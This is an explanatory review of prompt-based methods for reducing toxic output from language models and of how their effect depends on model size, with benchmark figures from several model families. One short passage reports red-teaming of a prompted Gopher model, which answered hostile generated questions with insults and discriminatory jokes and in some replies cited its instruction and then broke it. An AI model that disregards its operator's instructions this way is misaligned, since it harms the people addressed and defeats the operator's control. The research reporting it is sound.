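# Steering language models away from toxic output with prompts, and how the effect depends on model size

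## What a learned prompt is and how toxic output is scored

A language model is a program that continues text. Models that learn from large amounts of web text pick up its insults and slurs, and they sometimes produce them even when the text they are continuing is harmless. Researchers call such output toxic. Developers can reduce it by training the model further, for instance on cleaner text. They can also leave the model unchanged and put a prompt before its input. The prompt can be a written instruction or a short sequence of numbers that a training procedure has found and that doesn't spell out words. Steering with a prompt takes little compute, and whoever adds the prompt can also remove it. How well it works seems to depend on the model's size, but published experiments disagree on whether larger models respond more or less strongly.

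### Vectors in front of a frozen model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen, 2022) writes this as p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. A *base model* has been trained only to predict the next token, with no later training to follow instructions or to be safe. A model's *size* is the number of parameters, or weights, set during training. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million parameters, and Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has about 7 billion.

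The network computes with numbers, so it first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an *embedding*, a list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. The length of this list, called the model's width, is 768 in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama-2-7B. A text of n tokens becomes a matrix with n rows. In the layers above, a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from the positions before it, so whatever comes first in the input can influence every token that follows.

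A written prompt such as "Be polite" works this way, but it can only use rows that already exist in the embedding table, one for each token in the vocabulary. In a *soft prompt*, training sets the numbers in the rows directly, so they need not match any word. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) represents the soft prompt as a matrix **P** with ℓ rows and d columns, where ℓ is the chosen length and d is the model's width. The program stacks **P** on top of the embedded input **E**ₓ and feeds the combined matrix [**P**; **E**ₓ] to the model as if it were ordinary text.

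Training then looks for the matrix that makes some loss as small as possible:

**P*** = argmin over **P** of L(**P**; D, θ)

Here D is the training data and θ stands for the model's own weights. The asterisk marks the best matrix found. When the data consist of inputs x paired with desired continuations y, the usual loss is

L(**P**) = − Σ log p(y | [**P**; **E**ₓ]; θ), with the sum running over the pairs (x, y) in D.

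The loss depends on how probable the model makes the desired continuation when the soft prompt is placed before the input. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how a small change to each number in **P** would alter the loss, and the training procedure moves each number a little in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this thousands of times. The calculation runs back through every layer of the model, but the update changes only **P**, leaving the weights θ frozen. Training a soft prompt therefore requires access to the model's internals even though it doesn't change them.

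The choice of loss adapts the first formula to reducing toxicity. The loss can use polite text as y, or it can be built from a *discriminator*, a second model that judges whether a text or a next token is toxic, or from a *reward*, a number that goes up as the generated text becomes less toxic. The experiments on toxicity differ largely in this choice.

### Prompt tuning and prefix tuning

Training a soft prompt at the input layer goes by the name *prompt tuning*, which comes from Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. A close relative, *prefix tuning*, reaches deeper into the network. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, proposed placing learned vectors at the front of every layer. Write hᵢ for everything the network computes at position i, across all its layers. Then

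hᵢ = **P**[i] if position i belongs to the prefix, and hᵢ = LM(zᵢ, h₍<i₎) otherwise,

where zᵢ is the token at position i and h₍<i₎ is what the network has computed at the earlier positions. In prefix tuning the training procedure sets what the prefix positions hold in all layers. In prompt tuning it sets only the bottom layer, and the frozen model computes the rest.

The extra control requires more parameters. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, one prefix position takes two vectors of 1,024 numbers per layer, or 49,152 numbers in all, while one input vector takes 1,024. The full prefix can also produce much better output. Li and Liang trained GPT-2 medium to turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences and scored the results by BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written references on a scale from 0 to 100. The full prefix reached 69.7, while ten learned vectors at the input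 alone reached 62.2, and doubling them to twenty did not help (61.9). Fine-tuning, which trains all of the model's weights on the task, reached 68.2.

Li and Liang conclude that written prompts have the least expressive power, input-only vectors more, and full prefixes the most. Input-only vectors rank above written prompts almost as a matter of logic, since any written prompt is also a possible setting of the input vectors. But the ranking describes what the best possible prompt could do, and training may not find that prompt. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting methods, notes that when training data are scarce, learned prefixes depend more on their starting values than prompts made of real words do.

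Soft prompts are also harder to read than written prompts, which at least show what the model was asked to do. Lester and colleagues looked for the vocabulary items nearest to each learned vector and found sensible clusters, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the vectors in sequence did not read as an instruction.

### How small a soft prompt is

The number of parameters in a soft prompt is its length times the model's width. Arif and colleagues use 50 vectors, which for Llama-2-7B is 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 parameters, or about 0.003% of the model's total. For GPT-2 small, 100 vectors have 100 × 768 = 76,800 parameters, or about 0.06% of the total. The table adds three sizes of T5, a family of Google models that Lester and colleagues used.

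| Model | Parameters | Vectors | Width | Trained numbers | Share of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 Small | 77 million | 100 | 512 | 51,200 | 0.066% |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 100 | 768 | 76,800 | 0.062% |
| T5 XL | 2.8 billion | 100 | 2,048 | 204,800 | 0.007% |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 50 | 4,096 | 204,800 | 0.003% |
| T5 XXL | 11 billion | 100 | 4,096 | 409,600 | 0.004% |

From T5 Small to T5 XXL, the prompt grows eightfold and the model about 145-fold, so the trained share of the parameters falls to roughly an eighteenth of its value in T5 Small. The share falls because the prompt grows only with the model's width, while the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width and with the number of layers.

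Soft prompts save storage. A fully tuned copy of T5 XXL takes up 42 GiB, and an operator who tunes the whole model for ten purposes must keep ten copies. With soft prompts, one frozen model serves all ten. They add some computation at run time, because the model has to process the added positions along with every input. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to methods that train few parameters, considers this a disadvantage, but Li and Liang found the slowdown from longer prefixes negligible on graphics processors.

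### Model size and prompt tuning on ordinary tasks

Lester and colleagues found in 2021 that a learned prompt of a few hundred thousand numbers has more influence on larger models, though one might expect it to have less. Their result is a large part of why later researchers expected learned prompts to improve with model size.

They used T5 in five sizes, from 77 million to 11 billion parameters. Such a *size series*, meaning models of one family that had the same training, makes the effect of size easier to isolate because little else varies. For each size, they trained soft prompts of 100 vectors on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English language-understanding tasks such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. They compared this prompt tuning with full fine-tuning of the same models. Prompt tuning did worse than fine-tuning at the smaller sizes, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.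 At 11 billion parameters, prompt tuning matched the stronger of two fine-tuning baselines, which trained one model on all the tasks together.

Soft prompts also beat written ones by a wide margin. T5 Large, with 783 million parameters and a soft prompt, scored above the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a written prompt containing worked examples. This comparison is looser because the models come from different families. Lester and colleagues also tried GPT-3's written prompts on T5, which scored far below GPT-3 models of similar size.

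Two of their side experiments matter for toxicity. In the first, they varied the length of the prompt. Most model sizes needed more than one vector to do well, but the largest model gave strong results with just one. They infer that "the larger the model, the less conditioning signal is needed". If this held generally, larger models should also be easier to steer away from toxic text.

The other experiment shows how fragile a size trend can be. T5 was originally trained to fill in marked gaps in a text. Lester and colleagues had to train it for a further 100,000 steps on ordinary text continuation before prompt tuning worked reliably. Without this extra training, the smallest model outperformed the next three sizes up. On many tasks those mid-sized models never learned to output a valid answer and scored zero. Three repeated runs gave nearly the same results, so bad luck in training does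 not explain the failures. Only the 11-billion-parameter model did well under every condition.

Later work gives limited support to the finding that the gap between prompt tuning and full fine-tuning closes as models grow. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up*, prompt tuning becomes comparable with full fine-tuning at around 10 billion parameters. *Efficient Prompt Tuning by Multi-Space Projection and Prompt Fusion* (2024) reports that scores on two SuperGLUE tasks rise from T5 Small to T5 Large for both full fine-tuning and the prompt methods, which is a weaker finding than a closing gap.

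None of this work tested toxicity, and the result does not automatically apply to it. SuperGLUE questions have right answers, and full fine-tuning provides a natural ceiling on performance. Because a sentence opening has no right continuation, a toxicity experiment instead measures how far a prompt shifts the model's output from its starting point, which may differ between model sizes.

### RealToxicityPrompts and its two measures

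Most of the experiments measure that shift on the same benchmark, *RealToxicityPrompts*, which Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built from a collection of web pages linked from Reddit. The benchmark's prompts, more clearly called "openings", are the beginnings of sentences that a model must continue. A steering prompt is placed in front of an opening.

Gehman and colleagues split the web pages into sentences, kept those between 64 and 1,024 characters long, and scored each one with the Perspective API, an automatic scorer run by Google's Jigsaw unit. It returns a number from 0 to 1, which its developers calibrated so that one can read it as a probability. By their definition, a comment is toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive others out of the conversation. The scorer has known biases. Because toxic sentences are rare online, the researchers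 drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale. They then removed non-English text, cut each sentence in half at a word boundary, and scored the halves separately. The first half became the opening.

The result is 99,016 openings, averaging about 12 tokens. The 21,744 that score 0.5 or more count as toxic, and the other 77,272 count as non-toxic. Half of the original sentences were chosen to score 0.5 or more, but only about a fifth of the openings do, because the offending words are usually in one half of the sentence. More than a third of the non-toxic openings therefore come from sentences that were toxic as a whole. This means the non-toxic openings are not a random sample of innocuous text, and a model that continues them as their human authors did will often produce something toxic.

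To test a model, Gehman and colleagues have it write 25 continuations of each opening, of up to 20 tokens each. They use nucleus sampling, a common procedure that draws each token only from the most probable candidates, here those that together hold 90% of the probability. The Perspective API scores every continuation, and two summary figures come out of it:

- *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest score among the 25 continuations of an opening, averaged over all openings. It describes how bad the worst output tends to be.
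- *Toxicity probability* is the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. It describes how often the model produces anything toxic.

For GPT-2 small the figures are 0.51 and 0.48 on non-toxic openings, and 0.75 and 0.88 on toxic ones.

GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 means that 48% of openings yield at least one toxic continuation out of 25, not that about half of what GPT-2 writes is toxic. If every continuation independently had a 2.6% chance of being toxic, the chance that all 25 were clean would be 0.974²⁵, or about 0.52, so about 48% of openings would yield at least one toxic continuation. Some openings are surely riskier than others, so the actual average rate per continuation is higher than 2.6%.

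The measure is deliberately strict, because a product that insults one user in forty is not safe. But it distorts comparisons. Halving the rate of toxic continuations from 3% to 1.5% lowers the toxicity probability from 53% to 31%, while halving it from 20% to 10% lowers the toxicity probability only from above 99% to 93%. A method can therefore look weak on toxic openings and strong on harmless ones even when it reduces the rate of toxic continuations by the same proportion on both. The same distortion can affect comparisons between two models that start from different rates.

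The number of continuations matters as much. With 10 draws in place of 25, a 3% rate gives a toxicity probability of 26%.

### Perplexity

A model that produces gibberish, or nothing, will score well on toxicity. Researchers therefore report a measure of fluency as well, usually *perplexity*. For a text of T tokens it is

exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ),

with the probabilities taken from a reference language model. A perplexity of 20 means that the reference model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower values indicate more predictable text, which usually means more fluent text, though dull repetition also scores low. For that reason many papers add a count of how many distinct word sequences the continuations contain.

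Papers use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. Gehman and colleagues measured how well their detoxified models predicted existing web text. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 18.04, and a version trained further on non-toxic text had 18.57, so the extra training did little harm to the model's general ability. Most later papers instead measure the perplexity of the steered model's own output under a larger model. These values depend on the choice of larger model and on how the output was sampled, so they are comparable only within a single paper.

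### Other methods that serve as comparisons

Five methods that do not rely on a learned prompt alone are often used as baselines. DAPT (domain-adaptive pretraining) changes the model's weights by training it further on non-toxic text, roughly 150,000 web documents with the lowest toxicity scores. PPLM (plug-and-play language models) leaves the weights unchanged and instead adjusts the model's internal activations at each step of generation, in the direction that a toxicity classifier rates as less toxic. PPLM is slow, and Gehman and colleagues measured 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

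GeDi (generative discriminators) and DExperts both use other language models to reweight the candidates for the next token. GeDi uses a model that has learned to write either toxic or non-toxic text on request, and applies Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each candidate token is to belong to toxic text. DExperts (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) uses two additional models, an "expert" fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic ones. It samples the next token from softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)), where z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the raw scores that the base model, the expert and the anti-expert give to each token, softmax turns scores into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the adjustment.

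*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) trains the model itself in a loop. The model generates text, a scorer rates it, and the results are sorted into five bands. The model then learns to associate each band with its own special token. Placing the least toxic band's token before the input makes the output less toxic. That token resembles a one-vector soft prompt, but training also changes the model's weights, with a penalty that keeps the model close to the original.

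Liu et al. and Lu et al. tested these methods on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) with 10,000 non-toxic openings, but they used only 1,000 for PPLM because it is slow.

| Method | Changes the model's weights? | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0.527 | 0.520 |
| PPLM | no | 0.520 | 0.518 |
| DAPT | yes | 0.428 | 0.360 |
| GeDi | no | 0.363 | 0.217 |
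| DExperts | no | 0.314 | 0.128 |
| Quark | yes | 0.196 | 0.035 |

PPLM looks useless in these figures, but it was the best method in Gehman and colleagues' own test, with a toxicity probability of 0.17 on non-toxic openings, compared with 0.48 for plain GPT-2. To save time, however, they drew only 10 continuations per opening for PPLM. With 10 draws, plain GPT-2 would also have scored lower, possibly as low as 0.23, so much of PPLM's apparent gain may come from the smaller number of draws. Quark's lead is probably real but overstated, because Lu and colleagues used the Perspective API both as the reward in training and to score the results.

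Quark's advantage in fluency is harder to assess. Lu and colleagues report a perplexity of 12.47 for Quark's output and 32.41 for that of DExperts, but they took the DExperts figure from Liu and colleagues, who measured a different baseline. Unsteered GPT-2 Large has a perplexity of 25.45 in Liu and colleagues' paper and 11.31 in Lu and colleagues' paper. Relative to the baseline in its own paper, Quark raises perplexity by about 10% and DExperts by about 27%. This still favours Quark, but the gap is much smaller than in the raw figures.

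## How toxic base models of different sizes are before steering

If larger base models are more toxic, a steering prompt has more toxicity to remove. Measurements on three series of models of different sizes are mixed. Size makes little difference to the standard RealToxicityPrompts figures, but when an opening is toxic, larger models tend to match its tone more closely, up to a few billion parameters.

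### Little difference on the standard measures

Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*. They compared five NVIDIA models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters, all trained on the same mix of 15 English datasets. Each model continued the full set of openings. Toxicity probability was 57% for the smallest model and 59% for the largest, and expected maximum toxicity was 0.56 and 0.57 respectively. Over the same range, perplexity on held-out text fell from 17.8 to 6.3, meaning that the larger models predicted text much better, though they were hardly more toxic. Wang and colleagues conclude that toxicity comes from the training data, not from model size.

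Human raters didn't find a consistent rise or fall in toxicity from small to large models either. For 300 openings, the researchers used the Perspective API to pick the most toxic of each model's 25 continuations, and five people judged each selected continuation. On average, between 42% and 45% of the judgements were "toxic".

Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, had earlier tested DeepMind's Gopher family, six models with 44 million to 280 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens from the MassiveText corpus. Rae and colleagues used a tenth of the openings and allowed continuations of up to 100 tokens, while Wang and colleagues stopped at 20, so only the trends are comparable between the two families. The table gives toxicity probabilities.

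| Family | Parameters | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 44 million | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Gopher | 117 million | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Gopher | 417 million | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Gopher | 1.4 billion | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Gopher | 7.1 billion | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| NVIDIA | 126 million | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| NVIDIA | 357 million | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| NVIDIA | 1.3 billion | 0.51 | 0.90 |
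| NVIDIA | 8.3 billion | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| NVIDIA | 530 billion | 0.51 | 0.88 |

In the Gopher family, toxicity rises with model size up to about a billion parameters and then drops, and Rae and colleagues see no clear trend. The drop may not be an effect of size, because DeepMind also trained the two largest models with much bigger batches and stored their weights at lower numerical precision.

Both groups also had the models generate text without a prompt. Text from the Gopher models had a mean toxicity between 0.072 and 0.079, with the two largest models at the low end. The training text averaged 0.098, so the models did not amplify its toxicity. Between 1.5% and 2.3% of unprompted texts from the four smaller NVIDIA models scored as toxic, compared with 3.9% from the 530-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues describe all five levels as similar, but the largest model's rate seems too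 high for that description.

### Larger models follow the opening more closely

Rae and colleagues found a different pattern when they grouped the openings by toxicity score and averaged the toxicity of the continuations in each group. Every model wrote more toxic text after more toxic openings. The increase was steeper for larger models, though this effect of size levelled off near 7.1 billion parameters. On average, the continuations still almost always scored lower than their openings.

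A small model can produce less toxic text simply because it fails to stay on topic. In one example, the prompt calls a politician a racist and a sexist, and has a toxicity score of 0.86. The 44-million-parameter model continued it with garbled campaign news, which scored 0.10. The 1.4-billion-parameter model continued the list of accusations, and its text scored 0.59.

Larger Gopher models were also better at recognising toxicity. Rae and colleagues showed each model up to 20 labelled comments and asked whether a new one was toxic. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The smaller models did no better than guessing, while the largest reached about 0.76. Purpose-built classifiers score well above that, but the result means the largest model has some usable representation of what makes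 a comment toxic, which a steering prompt could in principle draw on.

Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, found a clearer rise in toxicity with model size. They built a benchmark of 425,000 openings in 17 languages and tested 62 models on a sample of it. Their cleanest comparison of sizes uses Pythia, a family of open models that share their training data and most other settings. Each model wrote ten continuations, of up to 512 tokens each, for each of 5,000 English openings. The main measure was *average toxicity*, the mean score over all continuations rather than just the worst one per opening.

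Average toxicity rose from 0.210 in the 70-million-parameter model to 0.295 at 410 million and 0.323 at 2.8 billion, then barely changed, reaching 0.328 at 12 billion. The share of openings with at least one toxic continuation out of ten also rose, from 0.375 to 0.493. Llama 2 shows the same trend, though with only two sizes. Its average toxicity across English, German, Spanish and French was 0.271 at 7 billion parameters and 0.298 at 13 billion.

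Jain and colleagues suggest that toxic language is among the rare material that only large enough models learn, much as larger models memorise more of their training text. Memorisation may also have affected their results, because they took some of their English openings from a subset of the Pile, which Pythia was trained on. Larger Pythia models may therefore sometimes reproduce the original continuation of a toxic page. This would make toxicity rise more steeply with model size than it would on text the models had never seen.

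### Why the measurements differ

Training data explains much of the difference in toxicity between model families. Rae and colleagues tested three models of nearly the same size, 1.4 or 1.5 billion parameters, trained on different text. With no opening text to continue, toxicity probability was 0.12 for the model trained on C4, a filtered web collection, 0.19 for the one trained on MassiveText, and 0.42 for GPT-2. Within the Gopher family, toxicity probability varied only between 0.13 and 0.20, even though the models' sizes spanned a more than 6,000-fold range. Jain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.015 between parameter count and toxicity across all their base models, and saw an effect of size only within families.

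Differences in the openings probably better explain why Pythia's toxicity rises with size while that of the NVIDIA models stays flat. Corpus differences cannot explain this, because each family used the same corpus at every size. Jain and colleagues cut whole documents in half, not single sentences, so their openings average about 400 tokens, compared with 12 in RealToxicityPrompts. A long opening from a toxic document gives a capable model more toxic material to continue. If larger models mainly differ in how closely they follow an opening, they should look more toxic than smaller ones on this benchmark and about the same on one full of short, mostly harmless fragments.

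The metric adds to the difference, since toxicity probability can hardly rise once it is high. Even the 44-million-parameter Gopher model has a toxicity probability of 85% on toxic openings. Average toxicity over all continuations is further from its maximum, so it has more room to rise. This is why Rae and colleagues could find a size trend in their averages but not in their toxicity probabilities, although both come from the same test.

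### Safety-trained and newer models

In models with safety training, toxicity does not clearly rise with size. Jain and colleagues tested two such families at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In Llama-2-Chat, average toxicity fell between 7 and 13 billion, then rose slightly at 70 billion, from 0.078 to 0.088. In Tulu 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, it rose and then fell. The differences were small in both families, and they draw no conclusion about size. All six models were far less toxic than the Llama 2 base models, so safety training mattered much more than parameter count. Models with safety training are therefore a poor guide to the toxicity of base models of the same size.

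More recently, *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) tested seven open models, including Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on toxic and non-toxic openings from the DecodingTrust benchmark. The base versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral had toxicity probabilities of about 99% on toxic openings and 20 to 22% on non-toxic ones. For the versions trained to follow instructions, the figures were 63% and 79% on toxic openings, and below 5% on non-toxic ones.

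These percentages are rough. Zhang and colleagues describe toxicity probability as an average score, but the average cannot be 99% when the expected maximum they report for the same models is around 0.85. They also did not compare different sizes of the same model family with the same training, so their results cannot show whether size affects toxicity. The results do suggest that base models released as late as 2024 still continue toxic openings with toxic text, as the Gopher models did.

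### Further training works less well on the largest model

Models that start out equally toxic may not be equally easy to detoxify. Wang and colleagues tried to detoxify all five of their models by further training, using two methods. DAPT trains the model on non-toxic web text, while SGEAT trains it on text it wrote itself. In SGEAT, the model writes 100,000 documents, starting from passages that tend to lead to harmless text. The Perspective API scores the documents, and the model trains on the least toxic half. The table shows toxicity probability over all openings, and the last two columns show how much SGEAT reduced it.

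| Parameters | Before | After DAPT | After SGEAT | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% | 37% | 30% | 27 | 47% |
| 357 million | 58% | 43% | 36% | 22 | 38% |
| 1.3 billion | 59% | 43% | 37% | 22 | 37% |
| 8.3 billion | 59% | 45% | 38% | 21 | 36% |
| 530 billion | 59% | 49% | 43% | 16 | 27% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models take more effort to detoxify. The ends of the table support this better than the middle, since the reduction hardly changes between 357 million and 8.3 billion parameters. However, they trained the 530-billion-parameter model with half the learning rate of the others, so each update changed its weights less, which may partly explain its smaller reduction. The human ratings also show this trend. SGEAT lowered the share of "toxic" judgements by 10 points for the smallest model, 8 for the next two, 6 at 8.3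 billion and 4 at 530 billion.

Training the largest model on twice as much self-generated data lowered its toxicity probability to 41%. Training it for five passes over the original data instead of three lowered the probability to 39%, but its average accuracy on nine ordinary language tasks fell from 64.6% to 58.8%.

Wang and colleagues also tested two methods that leave the original weights frozen. One uses *adapters*, small trainable layers inserted into each layer of the network. Adapters had no clear advantage over training the whole model at 1.3 billion parameters, but they did at 530 billion. With SGEAT data, toxicity probability ended at 41%, compared with 43% from training all the weights, and perplexity rose from 6.27 to 7.22 instead of 7.86. The researchers stopped training them once toxicity had reached a similar level, so the adapters' advantage was mostly in fluency.

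Prefix tuning did worse. Wang and colleagues tried it only on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, using the DAPT data and prefixes of 128, 256 and 512 positions. The best prefix lowered toxicity probability from 59% to 48%, compared with 45% for the best adapter and 43% for training the whole model. The longest prefix was the least effective, at 50%, and had the highest perplexity. They suspect that long prefixes add irrelevant context, and they note that an adapter of the matching size has about twice as many parameters. Because they tested only one model size, their results don't show whether prefixes work better or worse on larger models. The training signal was also weak, because it only made clean text more probable and did not directly penalise toxic continuations.

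### Absolute and relative reductions

If toxicity is t₀ without steering and t₁ with it, the absolute reduction is t₀ − t₁ and the relative reduction is (t₀ − t₁)/t₀. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, both measures rank the five models the same way because all five start at nearly the same toxicity. The two are still easy to confuse. In a later version of the paper, Wang and colleagues write that their method reduces toxic outputs from the 530-billion-parameter model by 27%, which matches the relative reduction in the table. The same number appears in the top row, but there it is the absolute reduction for the smallest model. A reader who compared the two figures without their units could conclude that size made no difference.

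When models start at different levels of toxicity, the choice between absolute and relative reduction can reverse the ranking of which model improved more. This is a practical problem for experiments with prompts. When Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested written prompts, their unsteered models became more toxic with size, whereas the Llama-2 models in a later soft-prompt experiment started at about the same level. Suppose a prompt halved the average toxicity of the smallest Pythia model, from 0.210 to 0.105, and cut that of the largest by 40%, from 0.328 to 0.197. The large model would have the larger absolute reduction (0.131 against 0.105) and the small model the larger relative reduction, and the large model would still be nearly twice as toxic.

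## Written instructions and example dialogues

Steering prompts written in ordinary text are the easiest kind to use, because they need no training and no access to the model's internals. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic and DeepMind found that prompts showing a polite assistant in conversation had more effect on large models than on small ones. In 2023, researchers at Meta found that a one-sentence request for politeness made their three smaller models less toxic but their largest model more toxic.

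### A prompt made of polite conversations

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tried to turn base models into helpful, honest and harmless assistants using only a prompt. Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in total, between a human and an AI assistant that is always polite, helpful and accurate. They wrote the conversations informally, before building any tests, and included no example of the assistant refusing a harmful request.

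Such a prompt works on a base model because the model continues the text it is given. After 14 conversations in which the assistant answers politely, another polite answer is a likely continuation. Askell and colleagues tested this on seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, not counting the embedding table. They trained each model on 400 billion tokens, mostly web text and books.

### Context distillation

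Such a long prompt takes up part of the limited stretch of text that a model can process at once, and it adds computation. Askell and colleagues therefore introduced *context distillation*, which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were present when it is not. Write C for the prompt, X for a piece of ordinary text, p₀ for the original model and p_θ for the model in training. The loss is

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

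D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The original model predicts each token of X with the prompt in front. The model in training predicts the same tokens without the prompt, and training adjusts its weights θ to bring its predictions closer to the original model's.

Fine-tuning a model on the text of the prompt would instead train it to predict more text like the prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with the list of numbers from 1 to 63. A model that has the list in its input predicts that 64 comes next. A model fine-tuned on the list gets better at counting, but it does not predict that a new text will begin with 64. Context distillation reproduces the behaviour of the model that has the list in its input.

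To carry it out, they ran the 52-billion-parameter model with the prompt in front of a mixture of ordinary training text and questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. For each token, they stored the 50 highest probabilities and added the rest together. They then trained models of every size to match these predictions. The smaller models learned to imitate the largest model's response to the prompt, which may have been better than their own.

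Distillation changes the weights, so an operator cannot undo it by deleting text. It also slightly reduces quality. In head-to-head comparisons, paid raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time.

### Effects on toxicity

Askell and colleagues drew 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts and sampled the usual 25 short continuations of each. They scored the continuations with an open-source classifier, whose scores on the openings correlated at 0.83 with those of the Perspective API. Their main measure was average toxicity over all continuations.

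Without steering, average toxicity rose steadily with model size for both kinds of opening. The trends were much less smooth for expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability, the two measures on which Wang and colleagues found almost no rise.

On non-toxic openings, the prompt and context distillation lowered average toxicity by similar amounts. On toxic openings, the reduction grew with model size, and only the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters showed the larger reductions. Toxicity rose with model size in unprompted models but tended to fall in prompted ones. The prompt therefore removed both a larger amount and a larger share of toxicity in larger models, so the effect of size cannot come merely from their having more toxicity to remove.

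On toxic openings, steering lowered expected maximum toxicity in the larger models but raised it in the smaller ones, so the result for small models is worse than it appears from the averages. A developer who cares mainly about the worst outputs would have been better off using a small model without the prompt.

The experiment combined example conversations with an explicit request, so its results do not show how much either alone would have improved the output. The unsteered models received only the opening, while the steered and distilled models received it inside another exchange, in which the human asks for help completing a sentence in a non-toxic way and the assistant announces a non-harmful completion.

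Askell and colleagues also had to stop the models from writing the human's next turn. Otherwise, models often finished the sentence and then added a cheerful thank-you from the human, which made the whole continuation look less toxic. This effect was larger than that of the prompt or of distillation. It was unrelated to the toxicity of the completed sentence, so counting these extra turns would have badly inflated the apparent benefit of steering.

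Askell and colleagues describe their prompt as a baseline. They note that methods designed to reduce toxicity, such as further training on clean text or filtering a model's outputs, can reduce it much more than the prompt does.

### A similar trend in Gopher

In the same month, Rae and colleagues reported a similar result for the Gopher family. Their prompt describes Gopher's role in a conversation, includes an instruction to be respectful, polite and inclusive, and shows the start of a dialogue with a user. They adapted RealToxicityPrompts so that the toxic text came from the user, and scored the model's replies.

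With the prompt, the larger Gopher models no longer wrote more toxic text than the smaller ones. Toxicity tended to fall slightly with size from 117 million parameters up, except in replies to the most toxic questions, where it stayed close to the level of the 44-million-parameter model. Rae and colleagues suggest that larger models may take better account of the prompt. They cite the Anthropic experiment as evidence that the effect holds across different models and toxicity classifiers.

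The agreement is encouraging, but the prompted and unprompted Gopher models received different inputs. One group answered questions and the other continued sentences. People tend to write differently in these two situations, and the models probably do too, so part of the difference may come from the dialogue format.

The prompt also offered little protection against deliberate attacks. Ethan Perez and colleagues used Gopher to generate hostile questions for a prompted version of the same model, which responded with insults and discriminatory jokes. In some replies, the model mentioned an instruction from the prompt and then broke it.

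### A polite request to LLaMA

In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) tested a much shorter prompt on four of Meta's base models. They ran all roughly 100,000 openings in RealToxicityPrompts twice, once alone and once after the instruction "Complete the following sentence in a polite, respectful, and unbiased manner:". Each time, they generated one continuation by choosing the most probable token at each step, instead of sampling 25. The table shows average toxicity as scored by the Perspective API.

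| Parameters | Plain | With the instruction | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.106 | 0.081 | −0.025 | −24% |
| 13 billion | 0.104 | 0.095 | −0.009 | −9% |
| 33 billion | 0.107 | 0.087 | −0.020 | −19% |
| 65 billion | 0.128 | 0.141 | +0.013 | +10% |

The instruction reduced toxicity in the three smaller models but increased it in the largest, which has 65 billion parameters. The smallest model had the largest reduction, so even among the three that improved, there is no sign that larger models responded better. Touvron and colleagues observe that toxicity increases with model size, especially with the instruction, but they do not discuss the instruction making the largest model more toxic.

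The increase is too large to be explained by chance in which openings the benchmark contains. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and have low averages, which limits how much they can vary, and with 100,000 openings the margin of error on the difference is at most about 0.003. But Touvron and colleagues tried only one sentence on one model of each size, and another polite sentence might have produced a different pattern.

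### How much the wording matters

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, show how much the effect can depend on an instruction's wording. They put eleven instructions in front of openings for Falcon-7B-instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model further trained to follow instructions. The scores are toxicity probabilities, based on 5,000 openings and an open classifier instead of the Perspective API. The table paraphrases the instructions.

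| Instruction | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|
| You are positive and always nice; avoid negative words | 0.233 |
| Be as thoughtful, respectful and cordial as possible | 0.259 |
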